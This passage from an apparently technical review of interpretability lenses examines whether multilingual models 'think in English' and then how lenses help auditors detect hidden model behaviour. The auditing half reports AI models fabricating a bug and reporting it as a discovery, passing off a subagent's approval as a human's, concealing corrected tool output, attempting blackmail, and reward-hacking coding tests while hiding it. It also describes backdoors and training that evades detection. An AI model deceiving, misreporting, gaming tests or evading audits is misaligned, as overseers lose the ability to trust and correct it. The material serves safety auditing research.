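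Tokenisation is another possible source of bias. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the detour through English is weaker for languages that have their own tokens, which would explain the early rise of Chinese on the repetition prompts. Their Estonian results don't fit this well, because Estonian also overtook English in the middle layers on those prompts, even though only one of the 99 Estonian words is a single token. The score may partly explain the Estonian result, since short fragments can begin many words.

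### Moving a concept between prompts

Readouts alone can't decide between these explanations. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, therefore copied activations from one translation prompt into another. In one example, the source prompt translates "book" from German to Italian, and the target prompt translates "lemon" from French to Chinese. They copied the activation at the last token, one layer at a time, for 200 such pairs on Llama-2 7B:

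| Layer of the copied activation | Typical output |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "Book" in Italian |

The activation at the last token therefore determines the output language from about layer 12, a few layers before it determines the concept. In the second half of the model, where the logit lens shows an English word, the same vector already encodes that the answer should be in another language. The logit lens doesn't show this, so an English readout doesn't mean that the model is about to answer in English.

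In a second experiment, Dumas and colleagues copied activations from the last token of the word being translated. They averaged these over five source prompts for the same concept, each with a different pair of languages, and inserted the average into the French-to-Chinese prompt. This raised the probability of the Chinese word for "book". If each language had its own incompatible version of the concept, the average should have been hard to use. Averaging over several prompts with the same two languages didn't raise the probability, so the gain came from mixing languages and not just from averaging out noise. The researchers found the same improvement in five other models, including Aya-23-8B and the largest Llama-2.

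The choice of languages weakens this result somewhat. One of the five source prompts has Chinese input, so the average includes an activation taken at the word the model has to produce. Leaving that prompt out would be a simple check.

Another of their experiments avoids the problem. They inserted averaged concept representations into prompts that ask for a definition, then compared the model's definitions with those in a dictionary. When the model had to write in English, no source prompt used English. Its definitions were about as good as, or better than, those it gave when asked directly.

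These experiments are good evidence against a separate concept for each input language, but they don't rule out translation into English. Dumas and colleagues model the activation for language i as a concept vector plus a language vector:

z_i = z_concept + z_language(i)

Averaging over languages keeps z_concept and blends the rest. If the model instead translates every input word into English, a vector for the English word "book" replaces z_concept. That vector is also the same in all five activations, so the average keeps it too, and both explanations predict that the average will work.

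Words that are ambiguous only in English could separate the two explanations. The German "Fledermaus" means only the animal, while the English "bat" can also mean a baseball bat. If a model translates "Fledermaus" into French by way of the English word, "batte" (the baseball bat) should get more probability than it does when the model translates the names of other animals. If the model instead uses a concept of the animal shared across languages, there should be no such rise. The result would be clearest if the rise appeared across many ambiguous words, since the model might resolve the ambiguity before the output.

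### Steering with English vectors

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, give the main argument for a larger role for English. They studied four models generating whole sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. In one example, Llama-3.1-70B continues a French sentence about a boat, and the logit lens shows "water", "lake" and "sun" before the French nouns, but no English for grammatical words such as "du" and "le". Across 720 generated sentences per model, nouns and verbs often had an English equivalent in the readouts, while prepositions and articles rarely did in Llama and Aya-23-35B. This difference counts against the idea that these models compose an English sentence and then translate it.

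The score is looser than the one for Llama-2. GPT-4o compared each generated word with a list of English words from the readouts and graded the best match from 1 to 5. A grade of 4 or 5 counted as "routing through English". The researchers checked 100 grades by hand, but they don't report how often a word gets a 4 or 5 when compared with a list from an unrelated sentence. The rule also counts an English word that appears at some layer whether or not the target-language word appears there too.

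Their tokenisation figures can test whether English appears because Mandarin words lack tokens of their own:

| Model | Mandarin words "routed through English" | Test words that are single tokens in Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 71% | 50 of 64 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 69% | 0 of 64 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 55% | 35 of 64 |
| Aya-23-35B | 41% | 47 of 64 |

Gemma and Aya have similar numbers of single-token words but very different rates, and Gemma's rate is close to Mixtral's even though Mixtral has no single-token words. The number of single-token words therefore doesn't explain the differences between models. The training languages fit the rates better at the extremes, since Aya's developers trained it on 23 languages and the study lists only English for Gemma, but they don't explain the gap between Llama and Mixtral.

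In the intervention, the most important part of the study, Schut and colleagues built a steering vector for each topic from sentences in one language, then added it while the model wrote in another. A second vector set the output language. A trial succeeded if the sentence contained the topic word and stayed coherent. Topic vectors from English generally worked best, even better than vectors from the output language. The researchers argue that vectors from all languages should work equally well if concepts are universal.

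English topic vectors could work better than the others because they are less noisy, even if the space isn't English-centred. A model with more practice in English may extract a topic more reliably from ten English sentences than from ten Dutch ones, even when the underlying concept is the same. Topic vectors from different languages have a cosine similarity of about 0.8, so about 64% of one vector's squared length lies along the direction of another. Dumas and colleagues found that averaging over languages helps, which suggests comparing the English vector for a topic with the average of the French, German, Dutch and Mandarin vectors. If the average works as well, the English vector was probably just the least noisy. If the English vector still works better, the case for an English-centred space becomes much stronger.

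Another result from Schut and colleagues is consistent with concepts being shared across languages. They blended the activations for "the capital of Canada" in two languages and had the models complete the prompt. Accuracy was generally between the accuracies for the two languages, and blending mainly changed the language of the answer. When one of the languages was English, the models tended to answer in English.

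### Models with other training languages

If English appears because of the training data, models trained on other mixtures should show other languages. Trinley and colleagues compared Aya-23-8B with Llama-3.1-8B and with Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B, a version of Llama-2 trained further on Chinese. For each of 54 translation tasks, they tracked the correct word in 13 languages, a comparison missing from the original study. They added up the logit-lens probabilities of the word's synonyms in each language, applied a threshold of 0.1 to reduce false matches, and measured the area under each language's probability curve across layers.

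On English-to-Chinese prompts, Llama's readouts were mostly English until the final layers. Aya's readouts also included several other languages between layers 20 and 27, including Japanese, which was neither the input nor the output language. In Chinese-LLaMA-2, Chinese dominated most layers. Across all tasks, the paper reports that Aya differed significantly from Llama in eight of the 13 languages, although it names only seven. Balanced training reduced English's lead in Aya, but English was still the most prominent language inside the model.

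The example prompts are a poor test of whether the model pivots through English because the input is already in English. An English word in the middle layers could be left over from the prompt. The French-to-Chinese prompts for Llama-2 don't have this problem.

The threshold can also make a model look more English than it is. Suppose a readout gives the English word a probability of 50% and the words in five other languages 8% each. A 10% threshold leaves only English, although the other languages total 40%. Because lens probabilities depend on the scale of the logits, a model with more concentrated readouts could seem to use fewer languages than another model, even if both rank the languages identically. Plotting each language's best rank without a threshold would avoid this. The missing normalisation step in the paper's formula, discussed earlier, is another reason to check the ranks.

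Chinese-LLaMA-2 is the clearest sign that the architecture does not fix the middle-layer language, but the cause of the change is uncertain. The model's developers both trained it on Chinese text and added 20,000 tokens to its vocabulary, so the change could come from the model's concepts, the new rows of W_U, or both. Schut and colleagues cite a similar result from a 2024 study by Zhong and colleagues, which found Japanese-centred readouts in two models with substantial Japanese training.

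### Multilingual prompts under the J-lens

The J-lens did well on the multilingual prompts in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Nanda's team also performed successful swaps on Qwen 3.6 27B, which matter more here because they show that later layers can use J-lens directions when the prompt is not in English.

A J-lens readout in English wouldn't show that the concept itself is English. If most of the texts used to fit the lens are in English, a language-neutral flower concept will usually make the model write "flower", so the lens will label it with that word. Fitting a second J-lens on Chinese text would test this. If the second lens labels the same activation 花, the language of the label comes from the fitting data.

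The experiment with Spanish passages adds a separate caution: a language's name in the readout needn't be what sets the language of the output.

### How strongly to word the conclusion

The evidence supports this sentence: "On simple word tasks in other languages, the logit lens shows the English word in the middle layers of Llama-2 and Mistral-7B before it shows the target-language word, and both models can translate from a concept vector averaged over several languages." The first half describes a readout, and the second rests on an intervention. Neither shows that the English word is a step in the computation, and none of these studies established the broader claim that "the model thinks in English." The sentence names the models because the studies of this question mostly used models from 2023 and 2024, and their results may not carry over to newer ones.

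Schut and colleagues would call this claim too weak. They conclude that models "make key decisions in a representation space closest to English" and suggest that single-word tasks may hide what happens in open-ended writing. Dumas and colleagues would instead strengthen the claim to say that the models use language-agnostic concepts. A sceptic about the lens could accept both halves of the claim and still attribute the English words to the unembedding matrix, since none of these studies measured how much the matrix favours English tokens.

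## Worked case: finding what a model does not say

In the multilingual studies, researchers knew which words to look for and what the right answer was. A safety auditor usually knows neither when trying to find out whether a model is hiding something, such as a plan to deceive the user or a suspicion that someone is testing it. The transcript alone may not show this, and a mistake can discredit a harmless model or lead people to use a harmful one.

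### One word in five audits

Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to transcripts from audits of Claude models and to a model trained to misbehave. "Fake" appeared in at least five of the cases, and its meaning differed:

| Case | Where "fake" appeared | What it seems to refer to |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmail scenario | Early in the prompt | The scenario, which the model takes for a test |
| Web search | Inside search results that the auditor had invented | The search results |
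| Search for a software bug | As the model decides to insert a bug and report it as a discovery | The model's own fabrication |
| Request for approval | As the model presents a subagent's approval as a human's | The approval |
| Ordinary coding request | At the first word of the reply | An intention to deceive, according to the researchers |

In the first two cases the model detects a deception, and in the next two it commits one. The readout alone doesn't distinguish detecting from committing, but the transcript does in these four cases. In the last case, nothing in the transcript points to deception, so the interpretation depends on the lens readout.

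In the web search case, Claude Opus 4.5 looked up recent interpretability research and received false reports that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. Its answer ignored them and described invented progress. The lens's top words at a position inside the false reports included "injection", "prompt", "fraud" and "poison". This suggests that the model treated the reports as a prompt injection, an attempt to manipulate it through text it retrieves. Someone who read only the answer might not have thought of that explanation.

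A suspicious word in a readout can have an innocent source. In another case, Claude Opus 4.6 silently replaced a tool's wrong output with the correct value, but "hiding" had appeared in the readouts before the tool returned anything. The researchers attribute the word to a system prompt that described tool calls as private. "Secret" appeared right after the wrong output, which fits concealment better, although the same system prompt could have contributed to it.

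The case studies don't report how often "fake" or "secret" appears in transcripts where nothing is wrong. They show that the lens can suggest a good explanation, but not how often its suggestions are right.

For the blackmail scenario, the researchers also checked whether suspecting a test affected the model's behaviour. They removed the directions for the 28 words described earlier, which they had picked from the top 20 on the same six prompts, and ran each prompt 30 times. The share of runs in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%. The model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from 0 of 180.

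In most of the altered runs, the model still declined on ethical grounds. These runs were compared only with the unaltered model, so removing an equally active set of unrelated words would be a useful control. Still, the result gives an auditor a reason to doubt that good behaviour in this test would carry over to real use.

### Models trained to misbehave

Researchers can check an auditing method on a model organism, a model they have deliberately trained to have a particular flaw. Gurnee and colleagues used two model organisms.

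MacDiarmid and colleagues built the first model, which cheats on coding tasks by exploiting the tests. They trained it on invented documents about such cheats, then with reinforcement learning on coding tasks, and finally with safety training that only partly fixed the problem. Gurnee and colleagues compared these three stages with a clean baseline on 40 ordinary coding prompts. They counted how often "fake", "trick", "fraud", "secretly", "hidden" and their variants appeared in the J-lens's top ten in the workspace layers.

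The counts were highest when the researchers started the reply with "I" and read the lens at that token. All three stages of the flawed model showed many of these words there, and the baseline showed essentially none. On a request for a function that checks credit-card numbers, the baseline's readout contained "code", "request" and "prompt".

Words such as "secretly" and "trick" were already common in the readouts after the first stage, before reinforcement learning had taught the model to cheat. The readouts may therefore reflect an early disposition to deceive, as the researchers believe, or just the subject of the training documents. To separate these explanations, one could train a model on documents that attribute the same cheats to other models. If the words also appear in that model's readouts, they are poor evidence of a disposition to deceive. The later stages fit the researchers'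 interpretation somewhat better, since the counts rose with reinforcement learning and fell with safety training.

The second model organism, from Marks and colleagues, tries to get high scores from the reward models used in its training by catering to biases it believes they have, and it conceals this aim. For example, it adds chocolate to recipes because it believes reward models score them higher. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in the J-lens's top 25 at the start of the model's replies, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared with the J-lens in a baseline model, or with the logit lens in the model organism.

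Someone who knows the hidden aim can easily count these two words. An auditor who didn't know it would see them in a list with "ai", "chat", "assistant" and "bot", and would have to notice that these two are unusual. If a baseline model is available, comparing its list with this one would help.

### How the flaw got there

Both models' training had concentrated on the flaw, which may leave unusually clear traces. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the training method matters. They gave two small models, OLMo2-1B and gemma-3-1b-it, harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines whenever the topic was military.

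The researchers planted each quirk in seven ways. In six, they trained a finished model further on example conversations, documents about the quirk, or pairs of preferred and rejected responses, each with or without unrelated data mixed in. In the seventh, they built the quirk into the model's original preference training, which is probably closer to how an unintended flaw would arise. They adjusted the training so that the seven versions showed the quirk about equally often.

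To score a lens, they applied it to the differences between the activations of the trained model and those of the model it came from. They then added up the lens probabilities of the quirk-related tokens among the top 100. If "submarine" has 5%, "naval" has 2% and the other 98 tokens are unrelated, this token relevance score is 7%. They reported the mean score at the best of three layers.

The score depends on how concentrated the probabilities are, so two models with the same top words in the same order can score differently. Computing it also requires knowing the quirk. For two other methods in the study, a language model that didn't know the quirk had to guess it from the output, which is closer to an auditor's task.

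Readability usually varied substantially between versions of the same quirk. No way of planting a quirk consistently made it easiest to detect across quirks, models and methods, but quirks from the original preference training were often harder to find. Quirks were usually harder still to find in "students", models that had learned the behaviour from the transcripts of a quirky model with a different architecture. The logit lens and the J-lens gave similar results, partly because they are identical at the last layer.

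The study's models have only about a billion parameters, so its scores are weak evidence of how well a lens works on a large model. But its main result gives reason to doubt any detection rate from a single model organism, including rates for methods other than the lens. Szablewski and colleagues recount that activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, had recovered secret words from models trained to give clues about those words. Success on one such model doesn't establish that a method would find a flaw with a different origin.

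### Backdoors in fine-tuned models

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger in the prompt switches on. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger may never see the behaviour, but can often compare the suspect model with the public model it was fine-tuned from. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* tests this comparison on backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B, including one that works a certain topic into its answers and one that complies with harmful requests.

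The comparison can use the models' weights, their activations on ordinary text, or their output probabilities. For weights and activations, the method extracts a few directions from the difference at each layer and decodes them with a lens. The score is the rank of a word that names the backdoor. If a model steers its answers towards whales, for example, "whale" should rank near the top.

Besides the logit lens and the J-lens, the study uses the J++-lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey developed. It sorts the activations at each layer into eight clusters, averages the Jacobians within each cluster, and takes a weighted combination of the eight averages, so each layer still has one matrix. The weights must be fitted on questions labelled with their intermediate concepts. Like the R-lens, the J++-lens also changes the backward pass to reduce noise.

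The J++-lens, applied to the weight differences, placed a word for the backdoor in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings and ranked the word higher than the logit lens did in all 12. The J-lens gave a better median rank across layers than the logit lens in 10 settings. But it rarely gave a better rank when the researchers combined the layers, because it raised the same unrelated tokens across many layers. The 12 settings are not independent tests, because they come from only five backdoors. One backdoor was trained in two ways, and each of the six resulting versions has an ordinary and an evasive variant.

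Training for the evasive variants penalised departures from the original model's behaviour on prompts without the trigger. This pushed the target word far down the lists from activations and outputs but hardly affected the weight comparison with the J++-lens. Reordering the model's hidden units hid the change from the weight comparison but hardly affected the activation and output lists. No method resisted both attacks, so an auditor who suspects deliberate concealment should use at least two kinds of comparison.

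The study also trained a control model for every backdoor, using the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Two apparent detections turned out to be misleading. In one, a method ranked the trigger highly in both the backdoored model and the control, because both had learned to recognise that text, so the comparison with the original model had found evidence of fine-tuning rather than of a backdoor.

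The paper presents its score as a way to compare methods, not as a detector, because computing it requires a target word that a real auditor doesn't have. A rank of 8 for "whale" is useful only if the auditor thinks whales are worth investigating.

### Silent recognition of a test

A planted quirk belongs to the whole model, but whether a model recognises a test may vary from prompt to prompt. Donnelly and colleagues labelled each response by whether it contained §, the sign their model had learned to add when it recognised an evaluation. They used the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how well the readouts predicted this label.

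Suppose two responses with the sign score 5 and 3, and two without it score 4 and 1. Of the four possible pairs of a response with the sign and one without, the response with the sign scores higher in three, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect score would give 1. A value near 0 means the score separates the groups but in the wrong direction.

The published word list, which compares "fictional" and "simulation" with 100 unrelated words, had a median AUC of 0.531 over four sets of prompts. A longer list, which compares words such as "benchmark" and "graded" with words such as "customer" and "production", reached 0.717. Both figures are for the last token before the model starts reasoning.

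That position was one of 11 that the researchers tried, and the longer list was the best of 22 scores there. The medians at some other positions, calculated from the results for each set of prompts, are much lower:

| Position | Published list | Longer list |
|---|---|---|
| First token of the user's message | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Last ten tokens of the message, averaged | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Last token before the reasoning | 0.53 | 0.72 |
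| Start of the reasoning | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| Halfway through the reasoning | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Four tokens into the response | 0.45 | 0.48 |

Across all 11 positions, the median for the longer list is about 0.53. Someone who had chosen a single position in advance could easily have concluded that this list was no better than guessing.

Choosing the best result also inflates it. With 22 scores and 11 positions, there are 242 combinations. If none of them carried information and their AUCs varied independently around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best would typically reach about 0.64. The real combinations overlap heavily, so this is only a rough guide.

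Chance doesn't explain all of the results, though. On WildChat, a collection of real conversations, the longer list reached 0.821, with a 95% interval of 0.790 to 0.851. Choosing the position on WildChat alone would have selected the same one, which gives 0.777, 0.657 and 0.516 on the other three sets. The signal is real on only some prompts, and an auditor wouldn't know in advance whether a new prompt is one of them.

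Other methods did no better at the same position. The best of ten linear probes had a median AUC of 0.661, and the best activation-oracle score had one of 0.632. These figures are also the best of several attempts.

The label is imperfect too. The sign appeared mostly on prompts that look like exam questions, a resemblance the original model often remarked on. It appeared on only 11% of the prompts where the original model had said it suspected the user was testing it, compared with 24% of the other prompts. A lens that detected this suspicion perfectly could therefore score badly here. The study gives good reason not to rely on these word lists as detectors, but it doesn't show that the lens misses every form of test awareness.

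### Can the transcript's own words do as well?

A readout is useful to an auditor only if it gives information that the text doesn't, and this needs checking. In one of the four sets, a collection of reasoning tasks called BBH, prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and this first word predicts the sign with an AUC of 0.973. The lens does worse on these prompts, where the longer list reaches an AUC of 0.777 just before the reasoning.

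At that first word, the longer list has an AUC of 0.975 and the published list has 0.022. Both values mean almost perfect separation, but the readouts only distinguish "Answer" from "Make". Without the baseline, 0.975 would look like a very strong detection result.

A stronger baseline is a classifier trained on the transcript's words. An online comment, which is weaker evidence than a paper, reports one such comparison. The commenter tested a ready-made lens for Qwen2.5-7B on a model that follows hints in its questions without saying so. The lens scored 0.746 on new data, while a classifier that counts words and gives rare ones more weight scored 0.690. The difference was smaller than the margin the commenter had set beforehand for calling the lens better.

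The commenter also tested the lens on versions of the questions without hints, keeping the labels from the versions with hints. The lens scored 0.591, which the commenter describes as chance, although the reported interval of 0.532 to 0.659 is entirely above 0.5. The questions themselves may therefore reveal a little about when the model follows a hint. A common problem is that the situations that lead a model to hide something may be easy to recognise from the text, even if the model never mentions what it is hiding.

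### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a detector flags 80% of the transcripts that have some property and 10% of those that don't. If 1 transcript in 100 has the property, a sample of 10,000 gives these numbers:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the property | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Doesn't have it | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,070 | 8,930 | 10,000 |

Only 80 of the 1,070 alarms are correct, or about 7%, so a flagged transcript probably does not have the property. The detector is still useful, since reading the 1,070 flagged transcripts instead of all 10,000 would find 80 of the 100 cases.

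The share of correct alarms depends heavily on how common the property is. It falls to 0.8% if 1 transcript in 1,000 has the property and rises to 89% if half of them do. Experiments with model organisms often compare similar numbers of flawed and normal cases, so alarms look far more reliable there than they would be in ordinary use.

This example also assumes an optimistic level of accuracy for the detector. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a sensitivity of 80% with 10% false positives corresponds to an AUC of 0.93. An AUC of 0.717 would give a sensitivity of only about 32% at the same false-positive rate, and about 3% of the alarms would be correct.

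The auditor can't tell from the number of alarms whether any are correct. In 500 transcripts without the property, the detector would raise about 50 false alarms, give or take 7. If 1% of the transcripts had the property, the expected number of alarms would rise only to between 53 and 54, which is well within the normal variation. The auditor therefore has to investigate the flagged transcripts.

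A second detector helps most if its errors are independent of the first one's. With independent errors and the same error rates, it would keep 64 of the 80 correct alarms but only 99 of the 990 false ones, so 39% of the remaining alarms would be correct. Two lenses applied to the same activation are unlikely to have independent errors, because a word such as "private" in the prompt can cause false alarms in both. A better second test is to check the files the model changed or rerun the prompt without the suspicious wording.

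### What an audit report may say

After a hit, the report should state what appeared and how often the same search flags ordinary transcripts, and then describe the follow-up:

| Evidence | Supported wording |
|---|---|
| A readout only | "'Fake' and 'fraud' reached the top ten as the model wrote its summary. The same search flags 10% of ordinary transcripts. We selected this transcript for review." |
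| A readout and a check of the facts | "The summary reports a bug that the model had inserted itself, as the file history shows. The readout led us to check." |
| A readout and an intervention | "Removing these directions changed the summary in 12 of 30 runs, compared with 2 of 30 for unrelated directions of the same size." |

In the second case, the finding is based on the file history and would hold even if the lens were unreliable. This is the best outcome for an auditor, because nobody has to accept an interpretation of the readout. The third case is evidence of an effect on behaviour, but claiming that the model intended to deceive would need more evidence.

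When the search finds nothing, the report can read: "The search did not flag this transcript. On models trained to have this flaw, it flags 80% of affected transcripts." The report should also include how the researchers trained those models, since the detection rate may not apply to a flaw that arose differently. In the example, an unflagged transcript has a 0.2% chance of being affected, which is low mainly because the chance was only 1% before the search.

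"We found no sign of deception" is too broad if the auditors searched for only a few words at a few positions. "The model is not deceptive" is broader still, and even Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that monitoring with the lens is sufficient. A report that clears a model therefore also needs evidence from its behaviour, including tests the model is unlikely to recognise as tests.
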